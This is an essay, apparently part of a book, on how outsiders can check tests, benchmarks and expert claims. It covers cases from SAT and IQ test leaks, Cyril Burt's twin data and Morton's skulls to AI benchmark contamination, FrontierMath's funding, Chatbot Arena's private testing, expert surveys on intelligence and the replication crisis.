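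According to Wainer's *Pyramid Power* (1981), even a detailed statistical analysis of almost 830,000 responses would have given ETS no clue to the pyramid error. Such an analysis flags a question when students who do well on the rest of the test tend to get it wrong. Strong students evidently gave the official answer often enough for this question to look normal, so someone had to read it and work through the geometry to find the error.

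### IQ questions in a court opinion

IQ tests are harder to replace than the SAT, because psychologists use the same questions for years. When Judge Grady upheld Chicago's IQ tests in the *PASE* case, he printed the questions and correct answers from all three tests. The publisher of the Wechsler tests failed to persuade him to seal that part of the opinion, and later threatened to sue anyone who reproduced it. Bersoff (1984), in *Social and Legal Influences on Test Development and Usage*, feared that Grady's ruling might do more to invalidate the tests than Peckham's ruling against them in California, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

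A later leak in Chicago did clearer harm. George Schmidt, a teacher, published pilot exams that the school district was still using. The district had to write new questions, which it said cost $400,000 and delayed the project by a year, Education Week reported.

Psychologists still disagree about letting lawyers see tests. The American Board of Professional Psychology's *Preserving Due Process* (2025) defends releasing them under a protective order, in which a judge forbids the lawyer to make them public. It argues that a lawyer can't properly question an expert about a test without seeing it, and that no test is known to have suffered from such a release. A reply, also published by the board, objects that a lawyer could obey the order and still use the questions to coach future clients, and that test publishers have no spare tests. The lack of known damage is weak reassurance, because successful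 coaching would be hard to detect.

### Contamination

A student who has seen an old exam may remember some of it, but an AI model may remember nearly all the answers in its training data, even if its developer never meant to include them. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of a benchmark's questions and gets a share *p* of the others right. Then

$$\text{score} = c + (1 - c)\,p$$

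A model that has memorised half the questions and gets 60 percent of the others right would score 80 percent, the same as a model that has memorised nothing and has a true accuracy of 80 percent.

Evaluators can write new questions of the same kind to tell whether a model has memorized the answers or can solve the problems. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote over 1,000 arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models did about as well on both sets. This suggests that contamination had inflated some models' scores but did not explain the best ones.

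### FrontierMath

Keeping questions off the internet doesn't help much if the developer has its own copy. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25 percent of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Fortune (2025), an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about the funding.

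Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding before o3's announcement. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that exposed the arrangement, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote that Epoch should have insisted on telling the contributors. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems.

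There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, but a holdout set can reveal only flagrant cheating. If the holdout has 50 problems and a model solves 25 percent of the other 250, its score on the holdout could easily be up to 13 percentage points higher or lower by chance alone. A model that had only memorised the solutions would probably do so badly on the holdout that Epoch would notice, but Epoch could easily miss an unfair gain of five or ten points.

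The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI's earlier figure came from a different version with more computing power, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch AI now lists its funders publicly in *Our funding*, which includes a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath. Disclosing OpenAI's role from the start would not have changed o3's score, but it would have let mathematicians consider that role when deciding whether to take part and given readers less reason to suspect the result.

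### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also get a flattering score without seeing any questions beforehand, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. These votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

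In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain would require a standard deviation of about 65 points among the versions' scores. Luck in the voting is usually much smaller, so most of such a gain would come from finding a version that voters really liked better.

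Choosing the best version is harmless if the company then releases it. But an experimental version of Llama 4 reached second place in April 2025, and the downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. Singh and colleagues also found that a company could gain an advantage by submitting identical or nearly identical models, so luck matters when competitors are close. The site's operators replied that they invited every developer to submit more models, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit fewer.

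*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers. That may be partly true. The private tests do not establish it, but they do show that readers need to know how many versions a company tried. The operators had records of this and could have published them without revealing any prompts.

### Secret questions and item-level results

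A third party can keep the questions secret from developers, as CAISI does with PortBench. This has the same weakness as Detroit Edison's offer of a psychologist, because sceptics have to trust whoever holds the questions. The secrecy is also imperfect, because if a model runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there and rely on the developer not to keep them.

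An evaluator could reduce both problems by retiring some of the questions every year and publishing them with their answers, much as the College Board does with the SAT. Critics could look for errors in the retired questions and use them to estimate how many errors are in the unpublished ones. They could also judge whether the test measures what its name suggests.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes broader disclosure, in which evaluators would publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its mark, instead of only an overall score. Its archive, OpenEval, already holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Researchers can use such data to find questions that strong models miss and weak ones get right, or to look for signs of contamination by comparing old questions with new ones.

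Wainer's result shows why outsiders need the questions as well as the marks. A wrong answer key can look normal in the statistics if most strong models make the same mistake as the person who wrote it. When the questions have to stay secret, evaluators could still publish the marks for each question under a code number. Outsiders could then check the margin of error and whether a handful of questions decided the ranking, but they could not find an error in the answer key by solving the question themselves, as Lowen did.

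### Cyril Burt's twins

In old studies of people, the equivalent of item-level results is each person's score, and researchers have often lost or withheld those scores. The best-known case involves Cyril Burt, for decades one of Britain's most influential psychologists, who reported IQ correlations for identical twins raised apart. Because such twins did not share a home, their correlation directly estimates heritability, provided that their separate homes were not similar.

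Burt reported on 21 pairs in 1955, more than 30 in 1958 and 53 in 1966. On one of his measures, the correlation was 0.771 every time. Adding new pairs should have changed it at least slightly. A rough calculation, assuming 30 pairs in the second sample, puts the chance of both later correlations matching the first to three decimal places at about 1 in 16,000.

Leon Kamin noticed the repetition and wrote in 1974 that Burt's numbers were "simply not worthy of our current scientific attention". Arthur Jensen had relied on those numbers in 1969. He went through Burt's tables, found 20 such repetitions and also concluded that the correlations were useless for testing theories. They disagreed about almost everything else to do with IQ, but both could check the published tables.

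No one could tell from the tables whether Burt had been dishonest or merely careless. In October 1976 Oliver Gillie, the medical correspondent of *The Sunday Times*, accused him of fraud after failing to trace two supposed co-workers, Margaret Howard and J. Conway. Leslie Hearnshaw, Burt's authorised biographer, began as an admirer but reached the same verdict in 1979 after reading Burt's diaries. When the sociologist Christopher Jencks had asked for the twins' individual scores, Burt had taken weeks to send them, and in his diary for January 1969 he described himself as "calculating" them. If he already had the scores, he only needed to copy them out. The British Psychological Society accepted Hearnshaw's conclusion in 1980.

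Robert Joynson (1989) and Ronald Fletcher (1991) then defended Burt in separate books. Some people remembered a Margaret Howard, and Burt might have copied old correlations into new tables without recalculating them. His secretary had burned boxes of his papers after his death in 1971, so the absence of records proved little. In 1992 the society announced that it no longer had a corporate opinion on the allegations. The diary entry is still hard to explain innocently, but without the original data nobody can rule out that Burt studied real twins and kept terrible records.

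Other researchers also studied separated twins. James Shields found a correlation of 0.77 between the twins' intelligence scores in Britain in 1962, and later studies found about 0.69 in Minnesota and 0.78 in Sweden. These results make Burt's correlation plausible, but they don't clear him of inventing it, because an expert who invented a number would have chosen a plausible one.

Burt's most valuable claim was that the separated twins' homes were no more alike in social class than homes picked at random. If true, this would have removed the main alternative explanation for the correlation. No other study has reproduced it, so scientists lost that evidence when they stopped trusting Burt.

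### Morton's skulls

In the 19th century, the Philadelphia doctor Samuel Morton collected about 1,000 human skulls. He measured their volume by filling them with seed, and later with lead shot, then ranked races by average volume, with white people at the top and Black people at the bottom. Stephen Jay Gould reanalysed the published figures in 1978 and again in *The Mismeasure of Man*, without measuring any skulls himself. The average for Black people's skulls was 5.4 cubic inches higher with shot than with seed, but the average for white people's skulls was only 1.8 higher. Seed is easier to compress than shot, so Gould suspected that Morton had unconsciously packed it more tightly into white people's skulls.

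In 2011 the anthropologist Jason Lewis and five colleagues reported that they had remeasured about 300 of the skulls in Morton's collection. They found that Morton's shot measurements were mostly accurate and that his few errors did not favour his ranking. They also found mistakes in Gould's analysis. Many readers took this as proof that Gould had been wrong about Morton, but as the philosopher Michael Weisberg pointed out in 2014, Gould had accepted the shot measurements. Gould's accusation concerned the seed measurements, and remeasuring a skull can't show how tightly Morton packed the seed.

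In 2018 the anthropologist Paul Wolff Mitchell provided better evidence on the seed measurements by analysing Morton's archived handwritten notes, which listed them for individual skulls. The measurements contained errors, but these did not follow the racial pattern that Gould had inferred. Mitchell also compared Morton with Friedrich Tiedemann, a German anatomist of the same period. Tiedemann obtained similar measurements but emphasised how much the groups overlapped and concluded that they were intellectually equal. Morton's bias therefore seems to have affected his interpretation more than his measurements.

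A more basic problem is that each racial average depends on which peoples the skulls came from. If half of the skulls in a category come from a people who average 75 cubic inches and half from a people who average 90, the category's average is 82.5. If three quarters come from the first people, it falls to 78.75. Jonathan Kaplan, Massimo Pigliucci and Joshua Banta argued in 2015 that a collection like Morton's could not support meaningful racial averages at all, whether Morton or Gould calculated them. Better measurements could not fix this. Skull volume also varies with sex and body size, and it is a poor measure of intelligence.

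Researchers may not be able to repeat the 2011 study for much longer. Morton obtained many of the skulls by robbing graves or from people who did, and some belonged to enslaved people. The Penn Museum, which holds the collection, apologised in 2021 and has begun to bury or return the remains. The families and communities concerned have a stronger claim to them than future researchers do, but the museum can keep careful records so that others can check the earlier work.

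### Restrictions on genetic data

Holders of genetic data have to protect living people. A genome can identify someone even without a name, and participants may have agreed only to medical research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) therefore requires researchers to apply for access to many genetic datasets and describe what they plan to study.

Some restrictions also depend on the topic. In 2022 the psychologist James Lee complained that the NIH was blocking research on the genetics of intelligence and education as potentially stigmatising, even when it had nothing to do with race. The Social Science Genetic Association Consortium, which publishes large studies of genes and education, makes users of its data agree not to compare ancestry groups. Its reasons are partly moral and partly scientific, since genetic predictors developed in people of European ancestry work less well in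 other groups and a difference in average scores can therefore be misleading.

In 2022, Cleveland State University dismissed Bryan Pesta, a tenured professor, after the NIH found that he had broken the terms of access to data used in a paper on ancestry and cognitive ability. His supporters called the dismissal an attack on academic freedom, but participants would have good reason to withdraw from a database that didn't enforce its terms.

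Privacy rules are easier to defend to sceptics than rules about topics, because they apply regardless of what the researcher hopes to find. If the NIH refuses access because a question is offensive, people who believe in a genetic gap in intelligence can say that it is hiding the answer. A refusal is more credible if the NIH explains why the data could not answer the question, or that participants had not consented to that use, and lets an independent panel review a sample of refusals.

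Secure computing can also help. UK Biobank now has most researchers work on its own platform, so they can analyse the genomes without taking copies away. A critic with access can rerun a published analysis there, but anyone without access still has to trust those who have it. Access increasingly depends on the researcher's country. In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from its controlled-access databases.

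### What each kind of access can detect

| What people can see | Who can use it | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published summary figures | Anyone who knows some statistics | Impossible or suspiciously repeated numbers, like Burt's | Invented numbers that look plausible |
| Validity studies | Statisticians, and courts with their help | A badly placed pass mark or poor predictions | A wrong answer key |
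| Questions and answers | Any careful reader, including future test-takers | Wrong keys and ambiguous wording | Bias that shows only in people's answers |
| Marks for each question, without its text | Statisticians | Rankings that depend on a few questions | A mistake that most strong test-takers share with the key |
| A list of every version tested | Buyers, journalists and competitors | Selective publication | Questions leaked to a developer |
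| Original records or specimens | Researchers with permission | Measurement errors and some fabrication | A sample that does not represent the population |

AI evaluators could immediately publish who paid for a benchmark, how many versions of a model were tested on it, and how each version did on each numbered question, since none of this would help a model memorise the answers. They can publish the questions themselves once they have replaced them with new ones.

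A regulator who has to act before then can appoint an expert to inspect the questions, preferably one whom both the developer and its critics accept. That protects the test, but everyone else has to take the expert's word for what it contains. Detroit Edison's union turned down this kind of arrangement.

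## Expert panels, surveys and signed statements

People who can't evaluate a test themselves often ask what experts think of it. Experts can answer by signing a statement, filling in a survey or writing a report together. After Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve* in 1994, American psychologists produced a signed statement within months and a panel's report within a year. The statement and the report agreed on many facts, but only the report identified questions the evidence couldn't answer.

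### Fifty-two signatures

Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist at the University of Delaware, offered the *Wall Street Journal* an essay arguing that critics of *The Bell Curve* were misrepresenting intelligence research. An editor declined it but said he would consider a short statement signed by 10 to 15 experts if it came within two weeks. On 13 December the newspaper printed *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) with 52 signatures. Its 25 conclusions included that tests measure intelligence well, that heritability estimates range from 0.4 to 0.8, and that there is no definitive answer to why racial groups' average scores differ.

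Half a dozen leading researchers had checked the draft. Gottfredson then invited 131 academics to sign it, without letting them change the text or telling them who else had signed. She published the responses in a journal in 1997:

| Response | Number |
|---|---|
| Signed | 52 |
| Declined: it does not represent the mainstream | 7 |
| Declined: don't know enough to say | 11 |
| Declined for other reasons | 30 |
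| No response by the deadline | 31 |

Newspaper readers weren't told how many people had refused to sign, or why. Eleven disagreed with the content, while 14 seemed to agree with it but refused because they objected to the wording or the newspaper, feared for their funding, or didn't want to join the controversy.

A signature also has to cover the whole list. If an expert has a 97 percent chance of agreeing with each conclusion, and the chances are independent, the chance of agreeing with all 25 is

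$$0.97^{25} \approx 0.47$$

Even if nearly all the experts agree with each point in a statement, half of them could still be unable to sign all of it. In practice people sign despite small reservations, so a signature doesn't show which points the signer would defend.

Critics mostly questioned who had signed. Donald Campbell, whose work with Fiske had shaped how psychologists validate tests, counted only ten measurement experts among the 52 signers and wrote that he, Lee Cronbach and Robert Sternberg had refused to sign. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, reported that at least 20 signers had received money from the Pioneer Fund, which it considers white supremacist. The statement relied on its signers' authority, so it was fair to examine their expertise and funding, though these criticisms don't show that any of the 25 conclusions is false.

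Some readers also took the signatures as support for *The Bell Curve* itself. The statement had no place for signatories to record reservations about the book. Robert Plomin, a behaviour geneticist who signed, said in 2015 that the basic facts were right but that some of Herrnstein and Murray's interpretations were "quite bizarre".

### Two surveys of experts

Survey respondents can answer each point separately. For *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* (1987), Snyderman and Rothman drew 1,020 names at random in 1984 from the membership lists of scholarly organisations in psychology, education, sociology and behaviour genetics. They received 661 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 65 percent. Two thirds of the respondents had written at least one article or chapter on intelligence or testing, and all of them could mark any question "not qualified".

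The experts' answers were more mixed than the 1994 statement. Some 58 percent favoured a general factor of intelligence, and 13 percent favoured entirely separate abilities. Of those who felt qualified to judge, 94 percent accepted at least one kind of evidence that IQ was partly heritable among white Americans. But the experts split almost evenly, 39 percent to 40 percent, on whether anyone could yet reasonably estimate how heritable it was. They wanted schools to keep using the tests but thought schools often ignored measurement error.

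Respondents rated the tests' bias against Black Americans at 2.1 on a four-point scale, where 2 meant "somewhat biased". Ten years later, Gottfredson's statement said that the tests were not culturally biased against Black Americans. The statement defined bias in terms of equal prediction, as Anne Cleary had, whereas the survey asked whether scores understated Black Americans' actual abilities. People who read the statement in the newspaper had no way of knowing that experts had given a different answer to a slightly different question.

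The survey's most quoted question was about the cause of the average IQ gap between Black and white Americans. Forty-five percent chose a mixture of genes and environment, 15 percent environment alone and 1 percent genes alone. Another 24 percent thought the data insufficient, and 14 percent didn't answer. Arthur Jensen's supporters cited these results as proof that he was in the mainstream. But as Christopher Jencks and Meredith Phillips pointed out in 1998, nobody knows how many of the 45 percent thought genes played a large role. Someone who attributed 2 percent of the gap to genes had to choose the same answer as someone who attributed 80 percent.

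Surveys also miss the people who don't reply. If a share *r* of the sample responds and a share *s* of the respondents gives some answer, the share of the whole sample who would give it lies between

$$rs \quad \text{and} \quad rs + (1 - r)$$

That range is 29 to 64 percent for the 45 percent figure. Snyderman and Rothman telephoned 40 people who had not replied and found no significant differences on the questions that enough of them answered, so the real figure was probably close to 45. Most said they had been too busy or didn't feel qualified.

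Heiner Rindermann, David Becker and Thomas Coyle repeated the exercise in 2013 and 2014 and published the main results in *Intelligence* in 2020. They invited well over 1,000 researchers, but at most 102 (about 8 percent) answered any one question. On average, those who answered attributed about half of the Black–white gap in the United States to genes. With so few replies, the formula can rule out almost no result.

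A survey can mislead when people who hold one view are more likely to reply. Suppose that 250 of 1,250 invited researchers hold an unpopular view. If 24 percent of them reply, because they are glad that someone finally asked, and only 4 percent of the other 1,000 do, the survey gets 60 replies for the view and 40 against. It would then show 60 percent support for a view that 20 percent of the invited researchers hold. Nobody knows whether this happened, but the genetic explanation has little support in the wider scientific community.

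Politics mattered more in the newer survey as well. The correlation between political orientation and answers about the gap was 0.48, so politics accounted for about 23 percent of the variation. Snyderman and Rothman had put that share at under 10 percent in 1984. Their figure is correct on average across the four groups of questions they analysed, but for views on test bias the correlation was 0.38, or about 14 percent of the variation. If opinions depend that much on politics, a survey's average depends on the political mix of the people who reply.

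### The American Psychological Association's task force

The American Psychological Association (APA) responded to *The Bell Curve* by appointing an 11-member panel led by the cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser. Several APA bodies nominated members, and the association chose the rest to cover a range of expertise and opinion. Three panel members, Thomas Bouchard, John Loehlin and Robert Perloff, had signed Gottfredson's statement, and a fourth, Sternberg, had refused to. The panel met twice in early 1995 and revised its drafts until all 11 members accepted every section.

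*Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1995) separated established findings from open questions. The established findings included that IQ scores correlate about 0.5 with school grades, and that their heritability rises from about 0.45 in childhood to about 0.75 in late adolescence. The open questions included what caused the Flynn effect and which features of a child's environment affect IQ scores. The report concluded that neither obvious flaws in the tests nor differences in income explained the Black–white gap. It found little direct evidence for cultural explanations and none for genetic ones, and described the cause as unknown.

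Gottfredson argued that the report only reinforced her statement, and she had a point on most of the facts. Both documents described the cause of the gap as unknown. But her statement added only that most experts thought environment important and that genes could be involved too, while the report laid out how much evidence there was for each explanation.

In January 1997 the APA's journal printed critical responses. Philippe Rushton and Richard Lynn, who had signed the 1994 statement, complained that the group had neglected evidence for a genetic explanation. Albert Yee, who had long objected to psychologists using racial categories without defining them scientifically, titled his response "Evading the Controversy".

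Members accepting conclusions their usual allies dislike is a better sign that a panel was right than criticism from both sides, which a poor compromise between a good argument and a bad one can also attract. Bouchard, a prominent twin researcher, endorsed the finding that a genetic explanation of the gap had no direct support. Sternberg, who thinks that IQ tests miss much of intelligence, agreed that they predict grades fairly well. When a panel is unanimous, however, readers can't see which sentences its members disputed, or who would have written them differently.

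### The General Aptitude Test Battery

Unlike the task force, an earlier panel gave advice on policy, and Congress overruled it less than three years later. The General Aptitude Test Battery was a set of 12 short tests, from vocabulary to moving pegs on a board, that state employment offices used to match people with jobs. In the 1980s the Labor Department began extending it to nearly every occupation. The department relied on the psychologist John Hunter, who had analysed 515 studies and concluded that scores correlated about 0.5 with job performance.

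Because Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average, the offices ranked applicants within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. The Justice Department objected that this was intentional racial discrimination. The two departments agreed to have the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, study the battery. Its committee's 1989 report, *Fairness in Employment Testing*, found that the correlation was only about 0.3.

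The two estimates differ largely because of how each side corrected the raw figures. Take a study with a raw correlation of 0.25 between test scores and supervisors' ratings. Ratings are unreliable, which hides part of the relationship, so analysts divide by the square root of their reliability. Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60 and the committee assumed 0.80:

$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.60}} \approx 0.32, \qquad \frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.80}} \approx 0.28$$

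Hunter then made a second correction. The studies covered people who already had the job, and their scores probably varied less than those of all applicants, which also lowers a correlation. If applicants' scores are *U* times as spread out, the corrected figure is

$$r_c = \frac{U r}{\sqrt{1 + (U^2 - 1)\,r^2}}$$

With *U* = 1.5, Hunter's 0.32 becomes 0.46. The committee left out this correction because Hunter had no good data on who had applied for each job. It also found that newer studies had lower raw correlations than the ones he had used.

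Hunter and his colleague Frank Schmidt kept defending the higher figure, and many psychologists kept citing it. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had routinely overdone the second correction, and they lowered the standard estimate for general ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31. Some specialists still dispute the new estimate, but the committee's figure has held up well.

The committee also recommended that the offices keep adjusting scores. It had found no sign that the test underpredicted Black workers' performance, so by Cleary's definition the test was not biased against them. Its argument was about errors. If two groups' average scores differ by one standard deviation and the correlation with performance is 0.3, their expected performance differs by only 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose an employer accepts everyone above the higher group's average:

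| Method of ranking | Accepted from higher-scoring group | Accepted from lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted test score | 50% | 16% |
| Actual future performance, if anyone could know it | 50% | 38% |
| Test score within each group | 50% | 50% |

Employers who use unadjusted scores therefore reject many people in the lower-scoring group who would have done well. Ranking within groups overshoots by 12 points, a smaller error than the unadjusted test's shortfall of 22. If Hunter's 0.5 were correct, the middle figure would be 31 percent, and within-group ranking would miss it by more than the unadjusted test does. The argument for a full adjustment thus depended on the lower estimate. The committee also wanted employers to see a second figure for each applicant, the unadjusted chance of performing better than average.

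The Labor Department proposed suspending the battery for two years to do more research. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991 before the department issued its final directive. The act banned adjusting scores or using different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The commission noted in 1993 that anyone still using the unadjusted test had no clear guidance on whether the government would accept it for a broad range of jobs.

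Congress rejected the committee's recommendation, but the vote doesn't show whether legislators accepted its estimate. A senator could accept that the correlation was 0.3, follow the arithmetic in the table, and still vote for the ban because he thought the government should never treat two people with the same score differently on account of race. Another could accept the same numbers and oppose the ban. The committee was credible if people who had hoped for 0.5, or for zero, accepted 0.3 as evidence, whether or not they accepted its policy.

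The committee made its estimate and its recommendation harder to keep apart by putting them in one report. Politicians who disliked the adjustment had little reason to study the validity figures, which mattered just as much for what came next. With a correlation of 0.3 and no adjustment, the test would turn away a great many capable applicants.

### Two letters about brain training

In October 2014 the Stanford Center on Longevity and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin published a statement by about 70 scientists on "brain games", computer exercises that companies sell to keep people mentally sharp. The scientists objected to claims that the games could reduce or reverse cognitive decline, saying they saw no compelling evidence for them. Two months later, more than 120 scientists and practitioners replied that growing evidence showed some training programmes did improve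 thinking, including in everyday life. One organiser of the reply, the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich, had co-founded a company that sells such a programme.

The second letter had more names, but that didn't help a customer decide whether to buy the games. The letters didn't fully contradict each other either, since a few good programmes could exist in an industry that mostly exaggerates. A review published in 2016 by seven psychologists, led by Daniel Simons, did help. They examined the studies that the companies and the second letter's organisers had cited, and found that people clearly improved at the tasks they practised, less so at similar tasks, and hardly at all at very different ones or in daily life. Many of the studies also lacked a proper comparison group. Anyone who disagreed with the review could point to the studies they thought Simons and his colleagues had misjudged.

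### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, is AI's nearest equivalent to the APA task force. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts, but the writers decide what the report includes. Like Neisser's group, the writers make no policy recommendations.

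The report names gaps in the evidence and explains the reasoning behind opposing views. For example, it describes some economists who expect new work to replace what AI automates, and others who expect wages and employment to fall. It also reports that experts disagree widely about whether AI systems could escape human control, partly because they expect different things of future systems. Readers can then see what would have to happen for either side to change its mind.

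When a report attributes a view to "some experts", readers can't tell how many experts are on each side. The phrase could mean five of the contributors or fifty. A short anonymous survey of the contributors, with the full spread of answers printed beside each disputed question, would show how many hold each view. The text would still be the better place to explain those numbers.

Expert reports go out of date faster in AI than they did in psychology. Neisser's group could spend six months on its report because intelligence research hardly changed in that time. At METR's latest growth rate, the tasks that AI can handle became about seven times longer between February and December 2026. The organisers have published shorter updates between editions, which help if they also revise the accounts of disagreement.

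Government support has also turned out not to depend on the science. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, and it did not publish a list of errors in the second.

### The statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In three sentences, it accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, of using safety as a brand, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject the company's attempt to amass power.

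The number of signatures grew from about 430 on the evening of 19 November (Frank 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*) to more than 1,000 five days later (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). The total is weak evidence of expert opinion, because nobody knows how many people saw the statement and chose not to sign. Gottfredson, by contrast, counted the people who refused to sign hers. Signatories enter their name, email address, title and affiliation on an online form, which has no space for agreeing with one charge but not another.

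The variety of the signers is more informative. They include AI safety researchers, such as Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, as well as novelists, several pure mathematicians and a former prime minister of Nepal. Leaders of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful models, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the signers "disagree on almost everything". This variety is some evidence against the suspicion that one faction was attacking a rival, but it also means that the signers are unlikely to agree on what a safe AI company would do.

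Readers can easily check some of the charges without relying on the signatories. Constantin reports the center's claims that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Readers can compare the old policy with the new one and look up the company's positions on each bill. Whether these charges justify the label "not safe" is a judgement that a Nobel prize in economics does not especially qualify someone to make.

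The signatures also don't show whether the signers think Anthropic is worse than its competitors. In July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, had reviewers grade nine companies in six areas. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first overall, with a C+, and led in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI led. No company got an A in any area. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed outright.

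Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chair and president, signed the statement four months later. Their signatures were consistent with the index, since the best company in a poor field can still be unsafe. But a reader could conclude from the signatures alone that they would rather trust xAI, or from the ranking alone that they were satisfied with Anthropic. The separate grades make both mistakes less likely, and would be even more useful if the institute printed each reviewer's marks next to the average.

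## Preregistration and the replication dispute

Even an honest expert panel will summarise misleading results if the researchers it relies on tried several analyses and published the one that worked. In the 2010s many psychologists concluded that researchers had done this across much of their field, including in research on why some groups do worse on tests. Their main remedy was to publish their plans before they knew the results.

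### How flexible analysis produces false findings

Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. Someone who tests for an effect that doesn't exist therefore has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, which means finding it anyway. For 5 and 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

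$$1 - 0.95^{5} \approx 0.23, \qquad 1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If a researcher runs 20 tests and reports only the one success, it looks like a discovery. Readers need to see all 20 results to recognize that one success is about what chance would produce.

Flexible analysis can make a false positive much more likely even in a single experiment. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated a researcher who could choose between two outcome measures, add ten people to each group if the first result fell short, adjust for sex, and drop one of three conditions. Each freedom alone raised the false-positive rate to between 8 and 13 percent, and all four together raised it to 61 percent. They then used such methods on real students to produce the impossible result that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people a year and a half younger. Each choice can be reasonable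 by itself, so an honest researcher may not notice that the results are influencing those choices.

### Preregistration and registered reports

To preregister a study, researchers write down their hypothesis, the outcome they will use to test it, how many people they will recruit, whom they will exclude and which statistical test they will run. They upload this plan to a public registry, which dates it and keeps the original version. Then they collect the data, run the planned analysis and report the result, whatever it is. They can still run other analyses, but have to label them exploratory.

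A journal can still reject a preregistered study because the result is dull. A registered report prevents this. Reviewers read the question and method before the researchers collect any data, and can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study. After the results come in, reviewers check only whether the researchers followed the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. FORRT, a network that teaches open research methods, recommends this format for replications because the journal cannot reject them over their results.

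### The 100 replications

In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did. The average effect in the replications was half as large as in the originals.

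The replications were big enough that about 92 percent should have succeeded if every original effect had been real and as large as first reported. The shortfall could mean that most of the effects didn't exist or that they were real but smaller than reported, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which. If every effect were real but half as large as reported, a replication with a 92 percent chance of detecting the full effect would succeed about 39 percent of the time. If instead 38 percent of the effects were real at full size and the rest were zero, about 37 percent of replications would succeed.

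Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, argued that the data were consistent with quite high reproducibility. Some replications changed the original procedure. One study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Another project repeated each of its studies in about 36 laboratories, pooled the data, and succeeded 85 percent of the time. Gilbert and colleagues also found that replications succeeded 60 percent of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan, but only 15 percent of the time when they had not.

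In *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (2016), the collaboration accused its critics of statistical misconceptions and of drawing causal conclusions from selected correlations. For example, endorsed replications may have succeeded more often because original authors who privately doubted their finding were less willing to endorse one. The collaboration concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings but did not yet warrant either.

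Part of the argument was about a measure that both sides had used, which asks whether one study's result falls inside the other's 95 percent confidence interval. It is tempting to expect this 95 percent of the time. But both results contain random error, so for two equally large studies of the same effect the figure is only

$$P\left(|Z| < \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.83$$

where *Z* is a standard bell-curve variable. It changes again if one study is larger. The psychologist Daniël Lakens (2016) called the measure "basically impossible to interpret" and thought the collaboration should not have used it.

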